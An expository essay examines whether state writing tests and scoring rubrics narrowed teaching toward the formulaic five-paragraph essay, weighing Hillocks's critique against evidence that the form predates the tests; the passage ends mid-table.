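# Scoring Rubrics and Formulaic Writing: Whether Teaching to the Criteria Narrows What Is Learned

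## State writing tests, scoring rubrics and the five-paragraph essay

In a timed writing test, students write an essay in one sitting on a subject they first see that day. Readers score the essay with a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually describes the work expected at each level. Most US states adopted such tests from the 1980s on. Over the same decades, many teachers taught the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three paragraphs of support and a conclusion. Critics of the tests think the scoring pushed teachers toward this formula, and that students learned to satisfy a rubric when they should have been learning to write.

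American testers gave up essays in the 1940s as multiple-choice tests of grammar and usage spread, because these were cheap to score in bulk. Large testing programs began to add essays again in the 1970s, according to *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* (2004), from the educators' association ASCD. An essay shows directly whether a student can write. State officials also reasoned that if teachers were going to teach to the test anyway, they would at least be teaching writing (Viadero, 2000, *Technical Difficulties*). Half the states scored student essays by the mid-1980s (Calhoon-Dillahunt, 2024, *The Politics and Public Policy of Large-Scale Writing Assessment*). Viadero put the number at 35 in 2000, and Hillocks (2003), in *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, counted 48 states with some form of writing assessment. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of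 2001 then required regular statewide testing and attached financial penalties and rewards to the results. It covered English language arts, mathematics and science but did not require a writing test, so each state decided whether writing would count (Geisinger, Römhild and Chin, 2012, *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*).

Where writing did count, a point on the scale could matter a good deal. Florida based each school's grade partly on the percentage of students who scored 3.5 or above on a scale of 1 to 6, according to the Florida Department of Education's *2013 FCAT 2.0 Writing Frequently Asked Questions* (2013). The State of Oregon's *The Essential Skill of Writing*, a guide for training scorers, emphasizes the line between a 3 and a 4 because it determines whether a student meets the standard for a diploma.

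### From prompt to score

The test begins with a prompt, a short text that sets the task. In an example that Hillocks reprints, Texas told students that some people want every teenager to do a year of unpaid community service after high school, and asked them to write a letter to a senator stating their position and giving convincing reasons. New Jersey's prompt described a fictional school whose fans had torn up the soccer field and whose principal wanted the school clubs to pay for the repairs. Neither prompt came with facts or readings to draw on. Test developers try prompts out on students beforehand so that special knowledge won't give anyone an advantage. This makes the prompts bland, and Viadero noted that safe subjects like school uniforms and summer vacations can leave students with nothing interesting to say.

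Time limits on state writing tests varied widely. Illinois allowed 40 minutes and Texas most of a school day. Mo (2014), in *Exploring Task and Genre Demands in the Prompts and Rubrics*, examined middle-school tests from 27 states, mostly from 2001 to 2006. Thirteen of the states set no limit, and ten set a fixed limit that averaged 52 minutes. The typical answer was two pages long. A few states used other formats. New York gave 11th graders texts to write about for three of their four essays, and Kentucky used portfolio assessment, in which students write and revise several pieces over a school year and scorers judge the collection.

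Florida's rubric covered focus, organization, support and conventions such as grammar and spelling. Every state in Mo's sample gave credit for organization and content. Rubric wording tends to be broad. In the State of Indiana's *Writing Rubric Grades 5-12* (2014), a paper at the top score stays on its topic and task and explores "many facets of the topic". Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a given essay does that.

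States therefore add benchmark papers, also called anchor papers, which are sample essays that show what each score looks like. Texas printed a short letter against compulsory community service as a sample of a 2, its passing score, with a comment explaining the score. The Florida Department of Education's *2012 FCAT Writing Prompts and Sample Essays* (2012) describes how a committee of educators read student answers and chose that state's papers. Scorers of the 2012 fourth-grade test used 18 papers, with a weak, a middling and a strong example for each of the six points. Geisinger and colleagues, who audited the scoring for the state, reported that trainers told scorers to compare essays with these papers more than with the rubric. In practice, then, a 4 in Florida meant an essay that resembled the papers marked 4. When the state tightened its expectations about grammar and supporting detail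 in 2012, the committee chose papers that reflected the change, and the share of students rated proficient dropped sharply. The auditors' best guess was that the students were writing as well as the year before.

The scorers trained for about three days. To qualify, they had to match an expert panel's scores on an average of 70 percent of essays across two sets. According to the same audit, trainee scorers asked how much of a story had to be about the camel in the fourth-grade prompt. The trainers said a mention was enough, since the prompt was there only to get students writing.

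After that, scorers read roughly 20 essays an hour, or one every three minutes. Two people scored each essay without seeing each other's marks, and the state averaged the results. They gave the same score 60 percent of the time in grades 4 and 8, and 56 percent in grade 10. Agreement alone does not make scores valid. The auditors observed that if every scorer gave every essay a 3, agreement would be perfect but the scores would be far less valid.

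Training can bring readers' scores closer together, but it can't do much about the variation in a student's writing, which may be good on one prompt and bad on the next. H. D. Hoover, an author of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, told Viadero what would happen if the top 100 of 400 students on a writing test were tested again the next day with a new prompt of the same type. At the reliability usual for such tests, only 43 of them would be in the top quarter again. Richard Shavelson, then dean of education at Stanford, thought a dependable measure needed six to ten tasks. Only seven of the 27 states in Mo's sample set more than one.

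### Holistic and analytic scoring

In holistic scoring, the reader gives the whole essay one overall score. A test developer cited in ASCD's guide compared this to answering the question "How was your flight?" The passenger considers the takeoff, the crew and the arrival time, and gives a safe landing more weight than the film, without adding up separate scores. In analytic scoring, the reader scores each criterion separately, and the state either reports those scores individually or totals them. Florida scored holistically, while Wisconsin's method was partly analytic, with one rubric for composing and another for conventions.

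An invented rubric, shorter than any state's, makes the difference easier to see.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | No clear position, or no evident order | A position, but the reader must look for it or work out how the reasons connect | A position at the start, with reasons in a clear order |
| Support | Reasons without explanation | Some explanation, mostly general | Reasons with specific and relevant detail |
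| Conventions | Errors make the text hard to follow | Some errors | Few or no errors |

Florida's tenth graders in 2012 had to persuade business leaders for or against part-time jobs for high school students. Suppose one student wrote:

> Students should have part-time jobs. First, a job teaches responsibility. Second, a job pays money. In conclusion, students should have part-time jobs.

And another:

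> My brother stocked shelves until eleven on school nights and failed chemistry. He also learned to calm down angry customers, wich no class had taught him. I would let students work, but not past nine.

An analytic scorer might give the first student 3 for organization, 1 for support and 3 for conventions. The second student might get 2 for organization, because the position arrives only at the end, 3 for support and 2 for conventions, because "which" is misspelled. Both students total 7, so only the separate scores show how differently they write.

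A holistic scorer has to choose a single level for each piece. The first is probably a 2. The second could be a 2 or a 3, depending on how far the brother and the angry customers make up for the late position. The benchmark papers strongly influence that choice. If every sample 3 opens with its position, the scorer will lean toward a 2.

Suppose the first student adds a made-up statistic: "Studies show that 92 percent of employers prefer responsible workers." A hurried scorer may still raise the mark for support from 1 to 2, although the writing is hardly better. The Florida Department of Education's changes for 2012 included a demand for relevant and plausible support in place of "contrived statistical claims".

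### The ability behind the score

Testers use the term "construct" for the ability they want to measure. For a writing test, the construct is the ability to write well, which includes much that nobody can show in 45 minutes. In his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick insisted on distinguishing the construct from the score, which is one of many possible indicators of it. He described two ways a score can mislead and thought both affected every test to some degree.

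A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. The writing tests in 12 of the 27 states that Mo studied did not direct students to revise their work, and only one state, Kentucky, had a rubric that stressed citations and references. On most of these tests, students who revised well or knew how to research a topic before writing had little chance to show it.

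A score may also reflect something other than the ability being tested, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower or raise a student's score. New York once asked students to argue for Suzuki violin lessons in school. The exam supplied background information, but some teachers wondered whether students from poor families would think Suzuki meant the car manufacturer. That confusion would be an irrelevant difficulty. Messick's example of irrelevant easiness is a musician whose sight-reading exercise turns out to be a piece the musician has already practiced. An opening paragraph that a student memorized before the test is a fairly close parallel, and so is the invented 92 percent.

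Messick acknowledged that people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, someone who considers a clear position and orderly reasons central to good writing will say that the first student deserved the 3 for organization, while someone who thinks organizing means finding an order to suit the subject will say that the scorer gave credit for a memorized pattern. Better scoring data will not settle that disagreement, because the two people want to measure different things.

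Construct narrowing happens when teachers teach, or students learn, only the part of the ability that the test scores. In Messick's terms, lessons then omit whatever the test omits. Irrelevant easiness adds to the incentive to narrow teaching, since an afternoon spent memorizing openings may raise scores faster than one spent learning to argue. Testing specialists use the broader term washback for any effect of a test on teaching, good or bad.

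People arguing about narrowing often confuse narrow tests, narrow teaching and narrow writing. Anyone can check whether a test is narrow from its prompts, rubric and benchmark papers alone. Whether the teaching is narrow depends on what teachers do. Some practice rubric-driven instruction, which means choosing what to teach and which tasks to set by what the rubric credits. Others ignore the test, and a teacher in a state with no writing test may still teach a single kind of essay out of habit. Writing is narrow when students write the same way whatever the task, which researchers can only check with work that students wrote for some purpose other than the test. A student who practices the five-paragraph essay every week might still write a good lab report. To support their account, critics have to show that the test is narrow, that it narrows teaching, and that this teaching narrows how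 students write.

### The five-paragraph essay

Older sources call it the five-paragraph theme, and its roots go back to school exercises much older than the state tests. On part-time jobs it would run roughly as follows:

1. **Introduction.** A general remark about teenagers and work, then the thesis, the sentence that states the essay's main claim: "Students should have part-time jobs because jobs teach responsibility, provide money and build skills."
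2. **First reason.** "First, jobs teach responsibility," with an example or two.
3. **Second reason.** "Second, jobs provide money," with an example or two.
4. **Third reason.** "Finally, jobs build skills," with an example or two.
5. **Conclusion.** "In conclusion," then the thesis and the three reasons again in slightly different words.

The outline still works if the writer replaces "jobs" with "school uniforms" and gives three other reasons. This appeals to a student who will not see the prompt until the test begins. It is also why critics call the result formulaic writing, meaning writing whose structure the writer fixes in advance, whatever the subject, purpose or reader. By this definition, an essay that has five paragraphs because its author had three things to say is no more formulaic than one that has seven.

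Giving credit for organization does not by itself require five paragraphs. But Daniel Ferri, a sixth-grade teacher in Illinois, told Viadero that students in his district learned to write a standard number of paragraphs, use approved transition words, and cover other items on the scorers' checklists.

### Three positions and five questions

Critics of the tests hold that the scoring system produced this kind of teaching. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* says that the rubrics and sample essays "become the curriculum". Other writers agree that the formula is widespread but attribute it to older causes, which would have kept it in classrooms whatever the states did. Defenders of the formula think that a set pattern helps people who are still learning to write, and that published criteria let every student know what scorers want. Some of these views are compatible, since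 a teacher could believe that the tests spread the formula and approve of the result.

They part on five questions:

- **Did the form of the test change what teachers taught?** If the critics are right, teaching should differ between states with different kinds of test. If the causes are older, it should look much the same.
- **Do scorers reward the formula?** Teachers may believe that it earns points when it does not, or it may earn more than the quality of the writing deserves.
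- **Does writing that students learn for the test carry over to other writing?** The defenders need it to, at least for beginners.
- **Can a different kind of assessment, such as Kentucky's portfolios, prevent the narrowing?** Teachers might simply find a formula for that as well.
- **Do language models that developers train on rubric scores fall into the same pattern?** In that setting the score itself serves as the training signal, and researchers can change the scoring rule and compare what the model writes.

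## The case that tests and their rubrics produced formulaic writing

The fullest case against the tests comes from Hillocks, a professor of English at the University of Chicago who studied the writing assessments of five states. His argument has four steps:

1. Students do not know the subject in advance and get no information about it, so most of them can offer only general opinions.
2. Scorers look for organization and elaboration, because they can't fairly grade students on facts the students had no chance to look up.
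3. The benchmark papers show teachers that a few unsupported reasons in a clear order are enough.
4. Teachers who want higher scores teach the cheapest structure that meets this standard, which is the five-paragraph essay.

The steps depend on each other. For example, if scorers required good evidence, teaching only the outline wouldn't help students on the test either.

### Reasons without facts

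Hillocks asks his readers whether they could write a cogent argument about school uniforms or compulsory community service in 40 minutes. He thinks most could not, even with the whole day that Texas allowed, because without data they could offer little but opinions. A Texas student had no way to find out whether a compulsory year of service would be legal, or how existing programs had worked.

Directors of state assessments told Hillocks that they could not hold students responsible for content. He took this to mean that scorers could not mark an essay down for lack of evidence. The rule protects students who know nothing about the subject, but it leaves scorers with little to judge except the language, the order of the reasons and how much the student says about each.

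Texas called the development of each reason "elaboration," and its scoring guides gave this more space than anything else. Teachers told Hillocks that it was the most important criterion for passing at every grade level. The written standard required students to develop their ideas clearly, logically and completely, with specific details, and Hillocks does not object to that. But one supervisor told him that she walked around the room during the exam and urged students to write more, without asking them to write better. Such prompting was illegal in Texas. Hillocks cites 1982 research by Bereiter and Scardamalia, which found that students write about as much as they would say in one turn of a conversation and, when encouraged to go on, add about the same amount again. Whether the extra writing earned points depended on what the state accepted as elaboration.

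### What Texas accepted

Hillocks analyzed the state's sample answers using a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In this scheme, a claim is a statement that the writer wants readers to accept. Evidence is facts that support the claim and that readers can check. A warrant is a general rule that explains why those facts support the claim.

In Hillocks's example, a teenager wants a parent to agree to a used 1996 Camry. One of her reasons is that the car is in good condition. That reason is a subclaim that needs its own evidence, such as the mileage or a mechanic's report. She might also mention that the present owner is a 67-year-old grandmother. This helps only if the parent accepts the warrant that older women tend to drive carefully and look after their cars. If the parent doubts the warrant, she will need to support it with what Toulmin called backing, perhaps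 insurance figures.

The Texas guide of 1993 contained a series of sample reasons on the community service prompt, running from a "bare" reason to one that the state called "fully elaborated". Paraphrased and sorted by Hillocks's analysis, the fully elaborated one looks like this:

| What the student wrote | Role in the argument | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory service would interfere with plans for college or work | Main claim | The statements below |
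| Students bound for college would forget most of what they had learned | Subclaim | None |
| Their chances of a high grade average would suffer | Subclaim | None |
| Some graduates plan to work for necessities | Subclaim | The writer pays $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX and its insurance |
| Keeping up payments on a first loan builds good credit | Subclaim | None |
| Some graduates have to help their parents with rent, groceries and medical bills | Subclaim | None |

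The student supports only the subclaim about necessities with a fact, and Hillocks doubts that the car is a necessity. The remark about credit could have served as a warrant for the claim that graduates need to establish credit, but the student was arguing that they need to pay for necessities.

Hillocks is perhaps a little strict here. Most readers know that people forget schoolwork over a year and would not ask for proof, and forgetting is a reason to expect lower grades. Still, the state offered this paragraph as its model of full development, and a teacher who studied it could reasonably conclude that developing an idea means adding several more ideas.

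The top-scoring essay on the same prompt, two levels above passing, has hardly more support. The student argued that a year of service would do more harm than good. The student wrote that the three months between high school and college are long enough to rest and buy supplies but too short to forget valuable material, while a year would be far too long. The only evidence is the student's own experience of how easily one forgets things over a three-month summer, which contradicts the claim that three months is too short to forget. The student then said twice, in different words, that a year away would hurt athletes who hoped to compete in college. The state commended the essay for "convincing evidence".

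The letter that earned a passing 2 is less developed. The student called unpaid service unfair, and added that most graduates go on to college and need summer jobs to help pay for it, and that driving around town costs money. The student also proposed using people who receive unemployment checks, on the grounds that they have nothing to do. Hillocks objects that this undermines the student's argument, because anyone who would conscript the unemployed has accepted that conscription is fair. That is a bit harsh, since the student was complaining about working for nothing and the unemployed would at least be drawing checks. But the student never explains why unpaid service is unfair, and gives no reason more than a sentence or two. State officials found "a minimally sufficient amount of evidence" in the letter, but did not explain anywhere in the guide what they counted as evidence.

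These are a few samples from one guide on one prompt. Hillocks writes that he could easily have drawn others from Illinois, where, as in Texas, few of the highest-scoring benchmark papers contained any evidence. So students could pass, and even get the top score, without supporting what they said. But the samples do not show that Texas wanted five paragraphs, so that formula must have come from teachers. The passing letter has four paragraphs, two of them a single sentence long, and its suggestion about the unemployed would not fit an outline of three parallel reasons.

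### From the samples to the classroom

Because the five-paragraph outline suits almost any prompt, teachers could prepare students without knowing the subject. The outline also leaves three places to elaborate. If a few loosely related sentences count as elaboration, a student can fill those places in an essay on community service while knowing nothing about it.

ASCD published the plan of a teacher who felt that standardized writing assessment obliged her to prescribe essays almost sentence by sentence. She required the usual five paragraphs and a three-sentence introduction that restated the prompt in its first or second sentence. Each body paragraph had a topic sentence, four or five sentences of discussion, including a compound one, and a closing link to the thesis. Hillocks interviewed a third-grade teacher whose students used "first, next, last" to make sure they wrote three body paragraphs.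 A principal in the same district described staff discussions about teaching kindergartners to say they had three reasons for something.

A student who follows such a plan may still run out of things to say. Thomas Newkirk, a professor of English at the University of New Hampshire, read a Texas test essay whose evidence looked manufactured and imagined that a rebel had written it as a parody. A teacher from Texas told him that students were coached to invent evidence if they got stuck. Thomas (2013) quotes Newkirk's account as an example of what happens when satisfying the rubric becomes a student's main goal.

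In LibreTexts' *The Five-Paragraph Theme Teaches “Beyond the Test”*, Bruce Bowles, an English professor in Texas, argues that testing companies also have a motive to favor the formula. They want scorers to agree because resolving disagreements takes time and money, and scorers can quickly agree on whether an essay has a thesis with three points and a topic sentence in every paragraph. This is plausible, but Bowles infers it mostly from what would suit the companies. Scorers in Florida matched on only about 60 percent of essays, so if the formula was supposed to make them agree, it did not work very well there.

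Hillocks's inference from the samples to classrooms is weakest on the pressure on teachers. Judging by the Texas samples, teachers could still have taught students to argue from evidence, and those students would presumably have passed too. Hillocks has to assume that most teachers lacked the time, training or inclination to do more than the test required. The kind of essay the state set may have influenced them more than penalties for low scores did. In his interviews, teachers in Illinois, where he considered the stakes low, concentrated on formulas even more often than teachers in Texas, where the stakes were high.

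### Compliance

If Hillocks is right, a high score may show little more than that a student followed the rubric. Mabry (1999) had already argued in *Writing to the Rubric* that states standardize writing tests to make scores reliable and easy to compare, but that good writing demands individual expression, so standardized writing is not good writing. Kohn (2006), in *The Trouble with Rubrics*, quotes her view that rubrics, designed as scoring guidelines, also become "arbiters of quality and agents of control" over what schools teach. Scorers agree most easily about things like spelling and organization, so teachers and students who work from the rubric will tend to put these first. Mabry also cited research in which students who followed the rubric tended to score higher but produced "vacuous" writing.

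Higher scores are expected, since a rubric defines what earns a score. The more serious charge is that the high-scoring essays are empty. To support it, someone has to read them without the rubric and find them poor, and that reader will have standards too. Hillocks names evidence and warrants as his standards. Individual expression is harder to recognize, and not everyone would want much of it in some assignments, such as a letter to a senator.

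Martins (2008), in *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*, thinks Mabry's complaint leaves room for better rubrics. All teaching constrains what students do, but on his reading, Mabry was troubled that the rubrics then in use forced students to comply with a poor model of writing, which she called "dismembered definitions of writing". Martins had long avoided rubrics but took them up while teaching large classes at a California state university, partly because students kept asking what he was looking for.

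### The objection to any rubric

Other critics think no list of criteria would be adequate. In *To Tell the Truth*, Broad (2003) traces the modern rubric to a 1961 study at the Educational Testing Service. Paul Diederich and two colleagues had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 student papers on a nine-grade scale, with no common criteria. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between readers' grades was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many measurements, to arrive at five factors: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. By Broad's account, nearly every large writing assessment since has used some version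 of this list.

Diederich's team called the disagreement disturbing. Broad thinks they should have studied it more closely, because it showed what competent readers value. Maja Wilson, a high school English teacher, reports in ASCD's *The View from Somewhere* that Broad later spent a year listening to a university's English teachers discuss student writing and identified 89 kinds of value in what they said. A typical rubric has four to seven categories.

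Broad thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who writes a rubric. If the rubric makes scorers set aside everything else they care about, they judge students by different values from the ones their teachers used. If scorers keep applying their own values, the rubric misleads students about how their work will be judged. Teachers could remove the mismatch by teaching only what is in the rubric, but that would be construct narrowing.

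The 1961 figures also show why people wanted rubrics. At a correlation of 0.31, a student's grade depends heavily on who reads the essay. Broad grants that rubrics made scoring real essays respectable and affordable when the alternative was a multiple-choice grammar test, and that they gave students and the public written standards they could hold graders to. The gap between 89 and five also depends partly on how finely the values are sorted, since many separate values could fit under "ideas" or "flavor".

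Wilson illustrates the objection with a scoring session where all but one of the teachers want to give a sixth grader's paper a 4, the top score. The dissenter finds the paper vacuous and would give it no more than a 2. The session leader goes through the rubric category by category until the dissenter has to concede that the paper fits its description of a 4. Wilson acknowledges that a category for originality might have helped, but she thinks even fifteen categories would leave out much of what teachers notice.

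Her 2006 book, *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment*, describes a piece by a student named Krystal that moved her but would have ranked very low on Michigan's rubric and on the widely used 6+1 Trait rubric. *Making it Messy* (Petersen, 2009) summarizes the book as arguing that teachers who write their own rubrics have the same problem, because any rubric reduces writing to categories chosen beforehand. Wilson would rather give students conflicting responses from several readers and let them work out what to do. Her examples are persuasive if one trusts the dissenter and Wilson's response to Krystal, but Diederich's 53 readers are a reason for some caution about trusting either.

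Kohn, a writer on education, worries more about rubrics that work than about rubrics that fail. He argues that people can all learn to give a 4 to the same essays if they accept someone else's narrow criteria. He accepts that a teacher might usefully consult a rubric as one of several sources when planning a unit, but he objects much more strongly to giving students the rubric to guide their work. A Michigan teacher told him that her students seemed unable to function without a grid of required items and point values, and unwilling to take risks. Kohn also cites psychological research in which too much attention to one's own performance was associated with shallower thinking, less interest and less persistence. But he admits that any assessment that keeps students asking how they are doing is likely to cause similar harm, so the research counts against grades as much as against rubrics.

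Newkirk (2000), in *Will the standards movement make satire (and good writing) obsolete?*, describes a drawing lesson based on scoring levels. The teacher showed the children a level 4 picture, which included a tree, the sky, clouds and the sun, and another that earned a 3 because these things were less clearly defined. The children drew their own pictures, rated a partner's, and spent the rest of the class making improvements, presumably by drawing the same features more clearly, until every picture had reached level 4 or gone up at least one level.

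### Bad tests or bad rubrics

A state could answer Hillocks by designing a better test, one that supplies facts with the prompt, allows more time and uses benchmark papers that contain evidence. Kohn would still object, because he holds that the problem is "inherent to the very idea of rubrics". In *De-grading Assessment*, Borman applies this objection beyond state tests to law schools, where a professor's own rubric may give a creative and persuasive brief a lower grade than a duller analysis that meets every criterion. Machera (2019) is milder in *I Am an English Teacher. Rubrics Are No Way to Teach Writing*, accepting rubrics for complex projects in which students may not know what the teacher wants but finding them often stultifying for essays.

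Hillocks himself wrote a scoring guide for Maine West High School, in a suburb of Chicago, where English teachers spent five or six weeks teaching ninth graders to argue. The guide gave credit for evidence, warrants, qualifications and replies to objections. At the start and end of the year, students wrote about security at a fictional school or shopping mall. They received tables of figures on topics such as theft and vandalism, and statements from people concerned, and had one class period to read and another to write. Raters scored essays from a random sample of about half the students, without knowing whether each essay came from the start or end of the year. The average gain was more than 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a school program.

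Hillocks reports no comparison group, so some of the gain may be a year's ordinary progress. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that any scoring guide leads to empty writing. This is also a clear case of teaching to the criteria, since Hillocks gave credit for the same skills the teachers had taught. He had changed the criteria and the material students worked with. The material alone would not have been enough. When Hillocks gave the shopping mall task to tenth graders in a Chicago public school, most of them avoided the evidence provided until they had had lessons on using it.

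### What the argument predicts

If the form of the test shapes teaching, formulas should be most common where prompts are bare and benchmark papers undemanding. Hillocks's interviews fit this pattern, with formulas common in Texas and Illinois and rare in New York and Kentucky. Teaching should also change when a state changes its test, and the outline should be less common in untested grades and in the years before the tests began.

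Formulaic essays should also score better than other essays with equally good ideas, and adding an unsupported reason should tend to raise the mark, as the writing researcher Les Perelman's coaching of students for such tests suggests. Even if scorers give these essays only middling marks, the tests may still have spread the formula, because a teacher with many weak writers may care mostly about getting their scores above 2.

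Kentucky also scored its portfolios by published criteria. If Kohn is right that such criteria are enough to narrow writing, then Kentucky's students should have written to them even when they chose their own subjects, a prediction Hillocks need not accept.

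## The case that the formula came from elsewhere

In 1959 the *English Journal*, a periodical for English teachers, published a "composition outline" by Victor Pudlowski that set out the five-paragraph theme. That was about 25 years before half the states were scoring student essays, so the formula did not begin with the state tests. Some people think it grew out of a much older school exercise, and that teachers kept it because they had too many students and too little training, and had learned to write that way themselves.

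### School themes

The exercise was the theme, a short composition that a teacher assigns for practice and then corrects. In 2009 Michelle Tremmel, who found Pudlowski's outline, began studying articles and books on composition teaching going back to 1897. Her *Laying Our Burden Down* shows that people complained about themes almost from the start of that period. Edna Williams wrote in 1912 that theme work on literature left the teacher "a nervous wreck" and the pupil with a horror of books. In 1917 William Hawley Davis quoted a student who thought the devil had invented the theme.

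H. W. Davis made a more careful complaint in 1922. He wrote that the theme had no definite audience, so teachers and students had nothing to emphasize except form. With no other way to judge a theme's worth, teachers measured it by the rules in textbooks. Davis called the composition "a great narrowing force". Hillocks's argument about Texas is nearly the same, except that state scorers replace the classroom teacher and what is missing is facts rather than a reader. If Davis was right, ordinary grading could narrow writing even without state scoring.

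Historians associate this kind of teaching with current-traditional rhetoric, which was at its height in American schools and colleges from about 1870 to 1920. According to Matthew Nunes's 2013 history of the five-paragraph essay, which *The History of the Form Revisited* summarizes, this approach put the finished product ahead of the process of writing. Rules for arrangement largely replaced invention, which in rhetoric means finding something to say. A student assigned a theme on thrift, for example, would learn where to put the main claim and how to build a paragraph, but would get little help finding things to say about thrift. Textbooks of the period gave directions for paragraphs and longer essays that closely resembled the modern formula.

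According to Robert Yagelski, a writing scholar whom Tremmel cites, this approach assumes that writers have complete ideas before they put them into words. If so, fixing an essay's structure beforehand does little harm, since the structure only has to present what the writer already thinks. But if people work out what they think partly by writing, an outline chosen on the first day may keep them from developing their ideas very far.

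Nunes argues that the theme is older than current-traditional rhetoric. American schools used it before the Civil War, following British practice, and a British textbook by John Walker that included rules for themes appeared in the United States in 1808. The directions called for an introduction, body paragraphs and a conclusion that summarized the argument. Nunes traces the practice to the 16th and 17th centuries and notes that John Locke mentioned it. In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), Locke objected that a boy assigned a theme had to discuss subjects he knew nothing about, and compared this to ordering people to make bricks without materials.

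The similar structure is not very strong evidence by itself, because much writing has a beginning, a middle and an end. There is stronger evidence in the similar purpose, because Locke's schoolboy and the Texas student writing about community service were both making an argument on a subject someone else had picked, mainly to show an adult that they could.

### Before the state tests

The five-paragraph version seems to date from the late 1950s. Duane Nichols defended it in 1966 as containing "the essence of generally acceptable essays". In 1976 Martin Nystrand wrote that the textbook market demanded some work on it, and he wondered whether in ten years it would still matter or be as obsolete as the Model T. Newkirk, who later criticized the Texas essay with the invented evidence, coauthored a 1977 article that Tremmel lists among the arguments against theme writing.

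Articles like these show that teachers knew the form and disagreed about it, but not how many taught it. Students' accounts are somewhat more direct evidence of what happened in classrooms. In *The Composing Processes of Twelfth Graders*, Emig (1971) asked eight students to describe their histories as writers and to compose aloud while she listened. The five-paragraph theme came up so often in their accounts, and seemed to Emig so distinctively American, that she called it the "Fifty-Star Theme". Eight students are a small sample, but they were not chosen on the basis of having a state writing test to prepare for.

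Mike Rose, who studied writer's block in college students, described a similar case in 1980. A capable student named Laurel knew that one paragraph of her paper had nothing to do with its opening. She included it because she believed an essay must always make at least three points, a rule she had learned in high school and again in her first college English class. Critics later blamed the tests for leading students to damage their essays in much this way to fill out a pattern.

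In *What Shapes School Writing?*, Applebee compares a national study of secondary schools in 1979–80 with a second study that he and colleagues carried out in 2009–10. At the time of the first study, there were no national tests, and only some states had subject exams, with lower stakes than those that came later. Yet students wrote almost entirely for the teacher as examiner. Teachers took about three minutes to present an assignment, and students usually wrote a page or less. One ninth-grade class had to describe the political, economic, social and cultural changes in Europe at the time of the Reformation. Applebee calls this a work of memory, since students were expected to report what they had already heard from the teacher or read in the textbook. The question also gave them an outline, with one paragraph for each kind of change.

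This history is evidence against the claim that state tests created formulaic writing, but it does much less to weaken Kohn's objection to grades and rubrics of every kind, because the students of 1922 and 1980 were also writing for a grade.

### A teacher named Leigh

An old tradition lasts only if people keep choosing it. *Learning to Teach the Five-Paragraph Theme* (Johnson, Smagorinsky, Thompson and Fry, 2003) examines how one early-career teacher, Leigh, came to choose this one. It follows her from student teaching into her first full-time job, using classroom observations and interviews about her teaching.

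Leigh's case partly supports the critics, because her state's writing test rewarded the five-paragraph form and the researchers give the test some weight. But they also point to her teacher education, her mentors and colleagues, her workload, and her own schooling. Writing five-paragraph themes had helped Leigh stay organized in secondary school, and she believed in them. In a passage that Tremmel quotes, the researchers say this experience predisposed her to accept the state's demands as "reasonable and fitting".

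On this account, the test met little resistance. A teacher who thought the form was bad for students might have taught it only for a few weeks before the exam, but Leigh had no reason to stop teaching it.

We can't know from the study what Leigh would have taught in a state without a test. Nearly everything around her favored the same form, and the influences can't be separated by studying a single teacher. Her belief in the form may also have come partly from earlier testing. She started teaching shortly before 2003, so she was probably in school when many states already scored essays, and a test may have shaped the lessons she later remembered as helpful.

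### Time and training

Other evidence suggests that Leigh was not unusual in falling back on what she knew. Steve Graham, who has studied writing instruction for more than 30 years, said his surveys of writing teachers suggest that teacher-preparation programs do not widely or systematically cover how to teach writing (Sawchuk, 2016, *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?*). He said teachers often use the five-paragraph essay because they encountered it as students and had little preparation for teaching anything else.

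Workload also encourages the formula. A teacher with five classes of 30 students would need 25 hours to read one essay from each student at ten minutes an essay. If every essay had its thesis at the end of the first paragraph and a topic sentence at the top of the next three, the teacher might read each one in three minutes, about the pace of Florida's scorers, and finish in seven and a half hours. Diane Freedman, a college teacher, suggested in 1991 telling students frankly that their high school teachers had assigned the form partly to save time on grading, "a motive we can't easily fault". Jeanetta Miller observed in 2010 that the form also spares overloaded students any decisions about organization. Tremmel adds that cuts to budgets and staff have made classes larger and teaching loads heavier.

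These causes would operate without a test, but they also support Hillocks's argument, since Graham's surveys provide some evidence for what Hillocks had to assume about teachers. A well-trained teacher with 60 students could see that the Texas samples were poor and teach students to argue from evidence anyway. A teacher with 150 students and no training in writing instruction is much more likely to take the samples as a guide. Large classes and weak training may therefore be why a bad test does so much damage, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether the test or these conditions are the real cause.

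Labaree (2019), in *The Five-Paragraph Fetish*, gives a broader explanation. He sees the five-paragraph essay as the foundation of a series of formalisms found at every level of American education, which make writing easy by removing what he calls "the messy part", making meaning. If this is right, the state rubrics and the formula share an origin, and the people who designed the tests had probably grown up with the same idea of an essay as the teachers. The idea is plausible but hard to test, since almost any fixed format in a school could count as support.

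### Origin and spread

The formula's existence in 1959 doesn't show how common it would have been in 2000 without state tests. A new incentive can make an old but rare practice nearly universal. Tremmel, whose survey supplies much of the evidence for an early origin, agrees with Hillocks that poor choices about assessment are the main reason the form is still used. Catherine Snow, a professor of education at Harvard, told Sawchuk that accountability tests contributed as teachers looked for ways to help students answer timed prompts.

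Applebee's two studies come closest to a comparison of teaching before and after the tests. For the second, his team visited 20 schools in five states and surveyed 1,520 randomly chosen teachers of English, history, science and mathematics. These are some of the changes they found:

| | 1979–80 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lesson time on writing of a paragraph or more | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| Typical length of an extended assignment | A page or less | Two pages |
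| High school English teachers who often had students share their writing | 16% | 41% |

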